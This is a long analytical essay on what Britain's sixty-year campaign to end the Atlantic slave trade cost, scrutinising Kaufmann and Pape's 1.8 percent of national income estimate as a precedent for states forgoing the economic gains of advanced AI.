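# The cost Britain paid to end the slave trade as a benchmark for forgoing AI's economic gains

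## Britain's campaign against the slave trade and the question it raises about AI

From 1807 to 1867 Britain worked to end the Atlantic slave trade, first by taking its own ships out of it and then by bribing, pressing and finally forcing other countries to leave it too. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the effort cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. (National income is what a country's residents earn in a year, and is close enough to GDP for the comparisons here.) The estimate measures the cost to a state of giving up a large and growing source of wealth on principle, which people often assume states never do.

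Advanced AI could bring large economic and military returns, but some researchers and campaigners want states to delay or forgo it because they think it is too dangerous to build. The cost Britain paid to end the slave trade might be evidence against the common reply that no state would turn down so much wealth and power.

### Sixty years of suppression

Burroughs reports in *Suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* (2015) that slave ships took an estimated 12.5 million Africans on board over the course of the trade, and that about 10.7 million reached the Americas. More than a quarter travelled on English or British ships, and in the 1780s and 1790s the British share was about 45 percent. British slave colonies also grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. So Britain was the leading slave trader when it left the trade, and the trade was still flourishing.

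In 1806 Parliament stopped British traders from supplying slaves to the colonies that Britain had recently captured from France, and in 1807 it banned the trade outright, effective January 1808. A religious minority had pushed for the ban for two decades before it found enough allies among the governing parties. Offenders could lose the ship and be fined £100 for every slave found on it, and from 1811 they could be transported to a penal colony for fourteen years.

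The 1807 ban ended the slave trade but not slavery itself. A separate Act in 1833 freed slaves in the British colonies, paid their owners £20 million in compensation, and required the former slaves to keep working as "apprentices" for another five to seven years. Parliament ended the apprenticeships early, in August 1838, after another round of mass petitions.

Stopping other countries' slave trade was harder. During the Napoleonic Wars, the Royal Navy could seize enemy slave ships as prizes. Soon after the peace, a court rejected Britain's claim to search foreign vessels in a case over a captured French ship, the *Louis*, and from then on Britain needed treaties. British diplomats wanted a "right of mutual search", under which the warships of either country could stop ships flying the other's flag, and mixed courts with officials from both countries to try the captured ships. They also wanted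 those courts to condemn ships fitted out for slaving even when they had no captives aboard, since otherwise a captain was safe until he had loaded captives. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle between 1808 and 1826 to end the trade, but for years none of them would accept terms that worked. Slave captains carried several sets of flags and papers and used whichever the patrol had no authority over, often the American.

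Britain kept a permanent squadron off West Africa from 1819. At its peak in the mid- to late 1840s, the squadron had more than 36 vessels and 4,000 men, roughly 15 percent of the warships then in commission and a tenth of the navy's workforce. Yet the trade continued at close to its old volume. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it averaged 525,000 slaves a decade from 1811 to 1850, or about 2.1 million people in total. Between 1808 and 1867, the navy intercepted more than 1,600 ships carrying about 160,000 captives. That is about one person intercepted for every thirteen shipped, and the true share must be smaller, because the interceptions cover sixty years and the shipments only forty.

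Britain began using open coercion in 1839, when Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent. Portugal signed a treaty acceptable to Britain three years later. In 1845 Brazil gave notice that it would withdraw from its 1826 treaty with Britain, and Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships. Pressure from the Act helped to produce Brazil's own law against the trade in 1850, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), but naval force also contributed. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours without a declaration of war, burned slave ships and depots on shore, and sent pursuit parties inland, and Brazil gave way by September.

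Britain was gentler with stronger countries. France had accepted mutual search in 1831, but British boardings caused so much anger there that Britain had to agree to suspend the arrangement in 1845. France freed its colonial slaves in 1848, during a revolution that owed little to British pressure. In 1858 the British navy began acting against slavers in Cuban waters, then pulled back for fear that the United States would seize the island. The United States did not agree to mutual search until 1862. Cuba, the last large importer of slaves, banned further imports in 1867.

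Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade. Burroughs, following the historian David Eltis, thinks the naval squadron may have limited the trade's growth, but that the large changes came only when London imposed its will on governments such as Portugal's and Brazil's. Many of the people the navy took off slave ships became apprentices in Sierra Leone or went to the West Indies as "free emigrants", and Burroughs finds their condition hard to distinguish from bonded labour.

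### The most expensive case on record

Besides the loss of nearly 2 percent of national income a year, Kaufmann and Pape count about 5,000 British deaths. The West Africa Squadron lost the most men, mainly to disease. They estimate that the equivalent toll for a country the size of the United States in 1999 would have been about 55,000. Most of the economic cost was income that Britain no longer earned rather than government spending.

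They wanted to know when states do expensive things for foreigners on moral grounds. They started with Britain, rather than a typical state, because it had "the most extreme value on the dependent variable", meaning that it was the costliest example they could find. They add that it may also have been the most successful. Their test for a *costly international moral action* is fairly strict. The state must justify the policy explicitly on moral grounds, the policy must on balance harm the material interests of the state's own citizens, and many or most of those citizens should recognise that it has costs. Only one case clearly passed. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which recipients need not spend on the donor's goods, averaged 0.23 percent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

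Because Britain's campaign was chosen as an extreme case, its cost can show that a state is capable of paying that much, but not how often states do. Kaufmann and Pape warn that evidence from the one case they built their theory on cannot show how far the theory generalises.

### What AI restraint would give up

In this comparison, *advanced AI* means AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work at or above human level. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might agree to stop short of superintelligence, limits the term to economically important domains. It lists breakthroughs in science, medicine and productivity among the possible benefits. Restraint would delay or prevent some of those benefits. It can mean a pause, a cap or a lasting ban, and the economic cost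 of these differs a good deal.

A pause stops development for a limited time, so the gains come later. If AI would have added 5 percent to a country's income every year, then after a one-year pause, income would stay about 5 percent below where it would have been for as long as that growth continues. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an early voluntary pause could use up the political willingness to pause, which will do much more good later, when the systems are more dangerous.

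A cap limits AI capability, or the computing power used in training, and leaves everything below the limit in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The economic cost of a cap depends on how much growth remains below the limit, and guesses about that differ so widely that the policy could be ruinous or fairly cheap. In the discussion under the essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one view is that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all growth. Another is that a complete halt at 2027 levels would still leave growth comfortably above 5 percent a year, as people adapted existing systems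 to robotics and other uses. Both views come from forum comments, not economic models.

A lasting ban gives up the gains for as long as it holds, possibly for good. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) puts the number of signatories at about 68,000. The prohibition could be lifted under these terms, but if the consensus never formed, the gains would never come. Because it would cover only superintelligence, development of AI at around human level could continue. A state that signed up might therefore keep much of the economic return, depending on where the drafters drew the line.

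In both cases the cost is mostly a *forgone gain*, income that people would have earned if the activity had continued. This is the main reason for comparing AI with Britain's campaign rather than with a war or a space programme, where the cost is mostly money spent.

### How the figure entered arguments about the long-term future

The British figure reached a wide readership through the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral tasks of the present, and he uses abolition as an example of a moral change that lasted and might not have happened.

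In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the slave trade because its economic interests had shifted away from the sugar colonies. If he was right, slavery was already on its way out and the abolitionists only sped up its end. MacAskill responds that slavery was still enormously profitable at the time. He also writes that enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2 percent of its annual national income from 1807 to 1867. Ending a trade that was already in decline would not have required so much spending.

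What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* trace the estimate to Kaufmann and Pape's article, and "almost 2 percent" is a fair description of their total of 1.78 percent. The word "enforcing" is less accurate, because ships, courts and diplomacy account for only a small part of that total. A reader could easily think that Britain spent a fiftieth of its income on patrols.

MacAskill asks how easily abolition might have failed, drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who had called the British antislavery movement a historical accident. Brown later took back the word "accident" in conversation with MacAskill, since the movement clearly had causes. He still told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely", though he granted that nobody can prove this either way.

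The book then turns to AI, which it links to abolition through values rather than money. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* describes the underlying hypothesis that civilisation is malleable now but will soon set in whatever form people leave it, and that the arrival of artificial general intelligence may cause it to set. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) treats British abolitionism as both the book's case study and a model for the longtermist movement. MacAskill's argument needs the 2 percent figure only to show that abolition did not pay for itself, and does not depend on other states being willing to pay as much.

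Rob Wiblin asked Brown in an interview whether giving up slavery resembled giving up coal and oil. Brown thought it "not a bad comparison", since each was built into the economy of its day. But he added that ideals had not been enough, and that the change also had to feel useful and beneficial to important people. This makes it harder to treat the 1.8 percent as a cost Britain bore for moral reasons alone.

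### From a past price to a future one

Nobody seems to have worked out the argument that because Britain bore this loss, states could bear the loss of advanced AI. It has to be pieced together from separate literatures on other questions.

The closest comparable argument uses the Covid-19 pandemic as its precedent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that the United States in effect "spent" about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade at least that high, so a comparable outlay could be worthwhile. As in the British case, much of the pandemic's cost was income that people did not earn. But Jones asks what a country should invest in making AI safer, not what it would give up by not building it. Americans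 in the pandemic were also protecting themselves, whereas Britain's campaign protected others.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also start from what governments ought to pay. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes. They consider the longtermist argument unsuitable for a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

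*The Selfish Moratorium* argues that if uncontrolled superintelligence is bad enough and likely enough, racing to build it has a negative expected value and a moratorium "ceases to be a sacrifice". On that view Britain is the wrong model, since Britons were not saving their own lives by stopping the slave trade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports critics' reply that each state would still gain by defecting while the others held back. The British record is relevant to this objection because slave traders under other flags quickly replaced the British ones.

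To get from the British campaign to a conclusion about AI, one would have to accept something like the following:

1. Britain really did lose about 1.8 percent of its income a year, compared with what would have happened without the campaign.
2. Britons knew about the loss and accepted it for moral reasons, not for some hidden gain.
3. What states would forgo with advanced AI is similar in size and kind.
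4. The political conditions that made the British state pay could arise again, in states that have military rivals.

Historians and economists can say a fair amount about the first two. The others depend on forecasts, and on a judgement about how much Britain's conduct in the nineteenth century can tell us about what other countries could give up today.

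## What the two percent counts, and how much of it was lost income

The first premise, that Britain lost about 1.8 percent of its income a year, rests on one table in Kaufmann and Pape's article. The table has eight rows, each giving a yearly average for 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
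| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade and goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Smaller exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Smaller exports to the West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Carrying sugar by sea | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, not 1.78, and the gap of 0.17 equals the West Africa row. This may be an addition error, but Kaufmann and Pape may instead have left the row out on purpose to avoid counting some goods twice. British merchants had dominated the supply of goods that traders exchanged for slaves in West Africa, and the slave-trade row already includes goods sold to slave traders. The article does not explain the gap or show how the figures were calculated. The source line under the table cites a 1999 work by the same two authors that is missing from the reference list.

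Government spending is a small part of either total. Suppressing the slave trade and compensating slave owners together cost 0.14 percent. Lost customs revenue adds 0.08 percent and higher sugar prices add 0.24 percent. The remaining 1.49 percent, about three quarters of the sum of the rows, is trade that Britons stopped doing.

So most of the cost was a forgone gain, which doesn't appear in a government's accounts. Estimating it requires a *counterfactual*, a judgement about what would have happened without the policy. The estimate here seems to assume that British slave trading and slave-grown sugar would have stayed profitable until 1867. That is plausible for the early years but less so for the later ones, given the risk of revolt. Haiti had left the slave economy after a revolt that began in 1791, and Jamaica had a large revolt in 1831.

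An average loss of 1.78 percent a year is a *level loss*, meaning that national income each year is lower than it would otherwise have been, by 1.78 percent on average. Over sixty years, that adds up to a little more than one year's national income. Slowing annual growth by 1.78 percentage points would have been far worse, leaving Britain's economy after sixty years at about a third of the size it could have reached.

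The costs were also uneven over time, which the average doesn't show. The compensation was a single payment in the 1830s, and the patrols cost most in the 1840s and early 1850s. From 1808 to 1814, attacking foreign slave ships cost Britain almost nothing extra, because it was at war with nearly all the slave-trading nations and, as Kaufmann and Pape point out, would have attacked their shipping anyway.

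The table covers more than the suppression of the slave trade named in its title. The slave-trade row, and presumably most of the West Africa row, come from Britain's own withdrawal from the trade in 1807. The compensation comes from emancipation in 1833. The rows for West Indian exports, sugar carrying, customs and sugar prices reflect the damage that both the 1807 ban and emancipation did to the sugar colonies. Only the 0.05 percent is the cost of making other countries stop, so quoting 1.8 percent as the cost of policing the Atlantic overstates it by a factor of about 35.

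The figure also covers only the cost to "British metropolitan society", meaning people in Britain. It leaves out the more than 800,000 people whom the 1833 Act began to free, by Marginal Revolution's count. Kaufmann and Pape list the slaves among the few in the empire who gained, along with Indian and Egyptian growers who competed with the West Indies. A calculation for the whole empire that fully counted the freed people's gains would show a smaller loss, and possibly none. But the narrower measure is the right one for judging what a state will give up, since the voters and taxpayers who could have stopped the campaign lived in Britain.

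### Checking the smaller rows

Three of the rows agree fairly well with other evidence. The compensation is the easiest to check. An average of 0.09 percent over sixty years adds up to 5.4 percent of one year's income, and Marginal Revolution puts the £20 million at about 5 percent of GDP. Kaufmann and Pape's other figures give nearly the same result. They put the national debt at £800 million, or about 225 percent of national product, which implies a national product of about £356 million in the early 1830s. The £20 million is 5.6 percent of that. Kaufmann and Pape seem to have divided the whole payment by sixty.

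The government borrowed the money, and taxpayers did not finish repaying it until 2015. The interest does not add to the true cost, because it only compensated lenders for waiting.

The historian David Eltis's estimate of the cost of suppression can be used for the naval, diplomatic and legal row. He put the cost to British taxpayers at no less than £250,000 a year for half a century, as the theologian Nigel Biggar reports in *The Truth about Slavery*. That is 0.07 percent of £356 million, and a smaller share of the larger incomes of later decades, so an average of 0.05 percent is about right. It may be a little high as a measure of extra spending, because Eltis judged that just after 1815 the West African squadron was close to the size Britain needed to protect its ordinary trade. Some of those ships would therefore have been there anyway. The crews that caught slave ships also received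 around £1 million in prize money for condemned vessels between 1807 and 1846, according to the historian Alan Lester, which averages about a tenth of £250,000 a year.

The sugar-price row also looks reasonable, or even low. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar until 1846, and Kaufmann and Pape report that this protection cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835. Eleven years of that cost, averaged over sixty years, comes to between 0.26 and 0.28 percent of the national income of the early 1830s. That is slightly more than the row's 0.24 percent, even though it leaves out the higher prices Britons paid for tropical goods before and after those eleven years.

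The article has no comparable figures for the trade rows, which make up most of the total and are the least certain part of it.

### Lost trade and lost income

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Manchester firm sells £1,000 of cloth a year in Jamaica, of which £600 pays for imported cotton and £400 goes to wages and profit. If the Jamaican market closes, British exports to Jamaica fall by £1,000. British income falls by at most £400, and by that much only if the owner and the workers find nothing else to do. If they can sell the same cloth in Brazil for £950, the lasting loss is £50 a year, a twentieth of the fall in exports to Jamaica.

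The same goes for ships and capital. A ship that had carried slaves could carry timber or cotton, and a merchant who had financed slaving voyages could finance other voyages. Britain's lasting loss was the difference between what these people, ships and capital had earned and what they could earn in their next best use, plus the income they missed while switching.

The article's labels for the trade rows, such as "reduced exports to British West Indies", seem to describe the value of trade. The article does not say whether Kaufmann and Pape subtracted what the same labour, ships and capital went on to earn elsewhere. If they did, this objection fails and the loss was about as large as they say. Otherwise, the rows measure how much business Britain gave up, which is a fair measure of disruption but a bad one of how much poorer Britain became.

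Some of the other rows are partly transfers between Britons. When less sugar came in, the Treasury collected less duty, but the people who would have paid it kept the money. Higher sugar prices took money from shoppers and gave part of it to merchants and West Indian estate owners, some of whom lived in Britain. The compensation moved money from taxpayers to slave owners, and the money stayed in Britain if the owner lived there.

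These rows still include some real losses. Payments to planters who lived in the colonies left Britain. Sugar also cost more to grow once the colonies could no longer import slaves, so part of the higher price covered extra work and expense rather than adding to the seller's profit.

The rows may also overlap. A smaller sugar crop means less freight for British ships, less duty for the Treasury and less income for the planters, who then buy fewer British goods. The table has a separate row for each of these. That is legitimate if each row is income that somebody in Britain lost, but if the rows are values of trade, the same lost hogshead of sugar can appear in several of them.

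The estimates below show how much the result depends on the share of the trade rows that Britain lost for good. They vary only that share and keep the government outlays, customs and sugar prices at their full value, 0.46 percent. The shares are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

| Share of the trade rows lost for good | Yearly loss with all rows | Yearly loss without the West Africa row |
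|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| A quarter | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A tenth | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Leaving out the West Africa row changes the total little, but the assumption about redeployment changes it by a factor of three. Also treating customs, sugar prices and compensation entirely as payments between Britons would lower the figure further, to about 0.2 percent on the last line, but that goes too far for the reasons just given.

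### How much of the trade was lost for good

The slave-trade row is the largest in the table and has the best evidence. In *Benefitting from brutality*, Rönnbäck, Daudin and colleagues (2026) pooled all the accounts they could find of transatlantic slaving voyages, from five countries and the years 1730 to 1830. From these they calculated a representative profit rate for Britain, France and the Netherlands between 1750 and 1795, which was about 11 to 14 percent of the money invested. That is the return on a whole venture, which tied up money for several years, so the yearly return was much lower. On a two-year venture, 12 percent is about 6 percent a year.

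Profits varied widely from voyage to voyage, but on average they were low compared with what investors could have earned elsewhere. If that was still true in 1807, the people who financed British slaving lost little by having to stop, and some may have done better afterwards.

These rates suggest that the slave-trade row in the table is mostly turnover rather than profit. A business that turns over 0.55 percent of national income and earns 11 to 14 percent on its outlay makes a profit of between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of national income.

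Eltis's estimates support the same conclusion. He calculated that "in absolute terms" the British spent almost as much on suppressing the trade from 1816 to 1862 as they had received in profits from it over the forty-seven years up to 1807. If the spending ran at about his minimum of £250,000 a year, the profits had been only slightly more than that. The slave-trade row, at 0.55 percent of £356 million, is nearly £2 million a year, or seven to eight times the profits. That is far too big to be the profit alone, but it makes sense as the value of everything that British merchants, shipbuilders and manufacturers sold into the trade.

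Besides profits, slaving paid wages to sailors, shipwrights and gunsmiths, who lost that income unless they found other work. Many of them probably did. According to a webinar held by History Reclaimed, a group of historians who object to what they see as one-sided criticism of Britain's past, most British shipowners found legitimate and fairly profitable business in a booming Atlantic economy after 1807. Some of the supposedly lost trade also never stopped. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge that after the ban British subjects kept slaving under other flags and British ports kept fitting out slave ships.

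The 1.8 percent is an awkward defence of Britain's record for people who also argue that the slave trade mattered little to the British economy. If they are right, Britain gave up little by leaving it. History Reclaimed's *Britain, Slavery and Anti-Slavery* (2021) quotes the historian David Brion Davis's verdict that other scholars have "wholly discredited" the idea that slave-trade profits contributed much to the industrial revolution, then cites the campaign against the trade as the most expensive moral action on record. Biggar makes both points and adds an estimate by the economic historian C. H. Feinstein that slave-trade profits probably supplied less than one percent of domestic investment in the late eighteenth century, when investment was itself only a fraction of national income.

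The reverse holds for the other side. Anyone who thinks that slavery made Britain rich should expect that ending it was expensive.

Abolition could have cost a lot even if the slave trade was a minor business, but only if most of the cost came from sugar. This is also the best defense of a figure as high as Kaufmann and Pape's. In 1805–06 the sugar of the British West Indies was worth about 4 percent of national income, and the West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. World demand was rising, but over the thirty-five years after the ban, output in the British colonies fell by nearly 25 percent while output in the competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent.

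On those figures, if the British colonies had kept their 55 percent of a market that size, they would have produced about 2.4 times as much sugar as they did. That overstates the counterfactual, because competitors would have grown more slowly with the British still in the market and prices would have been lower, but it gives a rough idea of the scale. The rows that depend on sugar (West Indian exports, carrying, customs and prices) add up to 1.09 percent of national income. A loss of that size is not absurd for an industry that had started at 4 percent and was still expanding, although the rest of the British economy was also growing quickly.

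Eltis supports this view in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, arguing that Britain led the way out of the trade just as the trade was becoming important to the world economy and labour was in great demand around the world. If he is right, profit rates from before 1795 understate what British slavers and planters could have earned in the 1820s or 1840s. The voyage accounts collected by Rönnbäck and colleagues run to 1830, but their representative rate covers only years well before the period that matters most here.

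Redeployment is also harder in practice than in the Manchester example. In a slump like the depression of 1829, a weaver who lost his West Indian orders might earn nothing for a while. Merchants could not transfer decades of contacts and credit in Jamaica to Buenos Aires. The abolitionists had hoped that trade with Africa in other goods would make up for the trade in slaves, but it did not.

Finally, the table may leave out a loss that would have built up over time. Biggar cites an argument, reported by the historian Kenneth Morgan, that Caribbean demand accounted for perhaps 35 percent of the growth in British exports between 1748 and 1776, and about 12 percent of the growth in industrial output in the third quarter of the eighteenth century. If a growing colonial market helped British manufacturers expand and improve, losing it could have slowed economic growth. This argument is harder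 to apply to the nineteenth century, because British industry did not stagnate after 1807. It found so many other customers that it is hard to argue it badly needed the planters.

This evidence doesn't settle on a number, but it suggests treating the trade rows differently. The slave-trade row probably overstates lost income several times over, while the sugar rows may be closer to the truth. As another illustration, if Britain permanently lost a tenth of the amount in the slave-trade row and half of the amounts in the rows for West Indian exports and sugar carrying, the total would be 0.90 percent. This leaves out the West Africa row and counts the other rows at full value. A loss of between half a percent and one percent of national income a year seems easier to defend than 1.8 percent, though the higher figure is not impossible.

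A loss of that size would still be large for a policy that mainly helped foreigners. It would be two to four times the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave on average in untied aid, but no longer clearly more than the figure for Norway, the most generous of them, which gave about 0.81 percent.

### What the navy cost

In Britain, people have also used the figure as a claim about the Royal Navy. The naval effort was substantial relative to the navy's size. Kaufmann and Pape count an average of fewer than ten ships on station off West Africa before 1835, about fifteen from 1835 to 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Lester quotes a passage from Eltis's book that also puts the peak at about 15 percent of warships and a tenth of the men. Biggar, using the same book, gives 13.1 percent of manpower at the height of the West African station. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee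 and Hui Ren Tan have since gone back to the archives and found that the patrols peaked at just over 14 percent of the fleet in the late 1840s and early 1850s, according to Marginal Revolution.

Those are peaks, and the squadron usually took a much smaller share of the navy's strength. It grew when new treaties allowed it to stop more ships, and shrank when the Admiralty needed vessels elsewhere, as in 1840, when Britain was assembling a fleet for the Opium War, and again during the Crimean War. France had an anti-slavery squadron too, and after an agreement with Britain in 1845 it doubled the squadron to twenty-eight ships, which took up a fifth of French naval resources.

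In October 2023 Colin Kemp, a semi-retired management consultant, launched a campaign for a memorial in Portsmouth to the men of the West Africa Squadron. Lester, who opposes the memorial, has traced the campaign's claims. Kemp said that in the 1840s the squadron took half of the naval budget and 2 percent of the country's GDP. The 2 percent is the 1.78 percent from the table, rounded up and attributed entirely to the squadron. The squadron's cost is only part of the smallest row, 0.05 percent, which also covers the diplomats and the courts, so the campaign overstated it at least fortyfold.

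The claim about half the naval budget may come from somewhere else. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, by a historian who has written a book on the squadron's officers, estimates that the operations at their peak took half of naval spending, or 1 to 2 percent of all government spending. These figures conflict, because together they imply that the whole navy took only 2 to 4 percent of government spending, which is hard to believe of the largest fleet in the world. Half the budget also seems too high for operations that used a seventh of the navy's ships and a tenth of its men.

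The second statement is believable, and it could easily have become "2 percent of GDP" when repeated. But government spending was much smaller than national income. Lester equates the £20 million in compensation with 40 percent of a year's government revenue, which makes that revenue about £50 million. One to two percent of £50 million is £500,000 to £1 million, or 0.14 to 0.28 percent of a national income of £356 million. So even in its most expensive years the squadron probably cost less than 0.3 percent of national income.

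Conversions into modern money have added to the confusion. The *Daily Mail* put the squadron's supposed half of the naval budget at up to £50 billion in today's money. Biggar, who supports the memorial, had earlier converted Eltis's £250,000 a year into between £1.38 billion and £1.74 billion, about a thirtieth of that. The result depends heavily on the method of conversion. Marginal Revolution notes that the £20 million in compensation is about £2.5 billion after adjusting for inflation, but about $170 billion as a share of the economy. The share of the economy better measures the burden, because Britain's economy was far smaller and poorer in the 1830s.

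An article in The Spectator cites both the figure of 1.8 percent of GDP and a cost of £1.5 billion a year. Modern British GDP is a little over £2 trillion, so 1.8 percent of it would be nearly £40 billion. The two figures are compatible only because the £1.5 billion is what the government spent, while the GDP figure is mostly trade that Britons gave up. A reader could not tell this from seeing them side by side.

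According to the same article, the cost of fighting the slave trade cancelled out much or all of Britain's profits from it over the previous century. This stretches Eltis's comparison, which covers forty-seven years on each side. The broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson had gone further in the *Sunday Times* in 2021, writing that the navy's operations cost more than Britain had ever earned from slaving. After a complaint to the press regulator, the paper added a note that the consensus among historians was against this.

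Lester also criticises Biggar for quoting Eltis in the *Daily Mail* without Eltis's opening words, "In absolute terms", which History Reclaimed's summary also leaves out. The words matter because the British economy grew greatly between the two periods, so a given sum was a larger share of national income in the 1780s than in the 1850s. Eltis went on to explain that the profits had been larger than the cost of suppression as a share of national income. Lester adds that Britons had profited from the trade for some 200 years, not forty-seven, so their total profits vastly exceeded what the navy later spent.

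But Biggar's longer essay includes the missing words. It also quotes another remark by Eltis, which Lester does not mention, that on a more reasonable assessment the costs of suppression were "certainly bigger" than the eighteenth-century benefits. Eltis therefore partly supports both men. In pounds, suppression probably cost about as much as two generations of slave merchants had made in profit, or somewhat more. Relative to the size of the economy, it cost less than those merchants had made, and the profits over the whole history of British slaving were much larger. The comparison is between taxpayers' spending and merchants' profits, and it leaves out the sugar trade.

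## Whether Britain knowingly acted against its own interest

A country can lose by a policy without choosing to, because its leaders expected a profit and miscalculated or because they wanted something else in return, such as control of the sea. Kaufmann and Pape's test for a costly international moral action rules out such cases. The action must have a moral justification and cause a net material loss, the public must know there is a cost, and most of the important political groups, especially the policy's strongest supporters, must bear part of it.

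They accept that motives are often mixed, so they ask whether the country lost on balance. If it did, self-interest can explain the policy only if people misjudged their interests, and the condition about awareness tests for this. The condition about who pays excludes what they call "a hijacking of the state", in which a small group gets its policy and everyone else pays for it.

Britain easily meets the condition about moral justification, with one exception. In June 1806 both Houses of Parliament resolved that the slave trade was contrary to "justice, humanity, and sound policy". But a month earlier the government had justified its ban on supplying the captured French colonies as a matter of national interest, arguing that Britain had no reason to strengthen colonies that France would probably get back after the war. Kaufmann and Pape call this a thin pretence that fooled nobody. When a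 critic in the Lords accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as policy, he replied that if this were true he would be glad of the abolition, though not of the disguise. The government seems to have hidden a moral aim behind a selfish one, the reverse of what sceptics usually suspect.

### Were the sugar colonies already failing?

The condition about net loss is the one historians dispute. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that West Indian slavery had been in trouble since the American Revolution. The islands had lost their cheap American supplies, their soil was wearing out, and the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) grew sugar for less. British manufacturers wanted open markets and had little reason to keep paying extra for colonial sugar. If he was right, abolition freed Britain from a burden, and most of the loss in Kaufmann and Pape's table never happened.

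The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had ended a healthy business. The title stresses the economic damage that abolitionists did to Britain (Leon-Ablan 2024). Kaufmann and Pape rely on this work for much of their evidence. Sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that share was rising, as was Britain's share of world sugar. In 1805–06 West Indian sugar was worth about 4 percent of national income, and trade with the West Indies was worth more than all of Britain's other trade with its empire. The decline came after abolition, and by 1850 the British colonies' share of the world's sugar had fallen from 55 percent to 15 percent.

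Kaufmann and Pape wrote in 1999 that historians had come to regard Williams's "decline thesis" as discredited. Yet Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, describes a general consensus in the twenty-first century that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery for economic reasons, a view he traces to Williams.

One reason is that the planters' position looks worse in the years just before 1807 than in the long-run figures. In *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009), the historian David Beck Ryden defended part of Williams's case. After the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue destroyed the world's largest sugar industry, growers elsewhere expanded production, and by 1807 there was a glut. Prices and planters' profits fell. Ryden argues that this crisis helped abolition pass Parliament, since an industry with too much sugar had a weaker case for importing more enslaved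 workers to grow it.

That may well explain the timing, but it is weaker evidence that Britain avoided a loss, because a glut lasts a few years and Kaufmann and Pape measure the cost over sixty. Planters in the older islands could gain from a limit on new slaves, which would hold down the supply of sugar and raise its price, but only if their rivals accepted the same limit. Cuba and Brazil went on importing slaves, and when world demand rose, they supplied the increase.

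The fall in Britain's share from 55 to 15 percent exaggerates the damage. British West Indian output fell by nearly 25 percent and competitors' output rose by more than 210 percent, but these changes would reduce the British share only to about 23 percent. Even if British output had stayed level, the share would have dropped to about 28 percent. Most of the fall therefore came from other countries' growth, and the size of Britain's loss depends on whether its own colonies could have grown in the same way.

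After more than a century of growing sugar, Jamaica and Barbados perhaps could not have expanded production much further. But Britain also had newer land in Trinidad and Demerara, which it annexed at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, as History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) notes. With slave imports, those colonies could probably have expanded much as Cuba did. This is the best reason to think the loss in sugar was real.

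The ports may also have lost from abolition. Derenoncourt (2025), in *Atlantic Slavery's Impact on European and British Economic Development*, found that a 10 percent increase in slaving voyages was associated with a 1.1 percent increase in a port city's population, and that in Britain this was distinct from the effect of overseas trade in general. This finding is compatible with low profits for slave merchants, because a port also grows by supplying ships and employing people. But it is a correlation from the years when the trade was running, so it doesn't show how well Liverpool replaced the business after 1807.

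Williams may also be partly right about who wanted abolition. Leon-Ablan cites Figueroa and Fouka (2023), who found that changed values and the economic interests of people who owned no slaves both contributed. A manufacturer who sold nothing to the West Indies and disliked paying to protect them could favour abolition for selfish reasons even if the country as a whole lost by it. The condition concerns only the country as a whole. Britain probably meets it, though with a loss closer to 0.5 or 1 percent of national income than to 1.8 percent, as discussed in the previous section.

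### Prestige, sea power and empire

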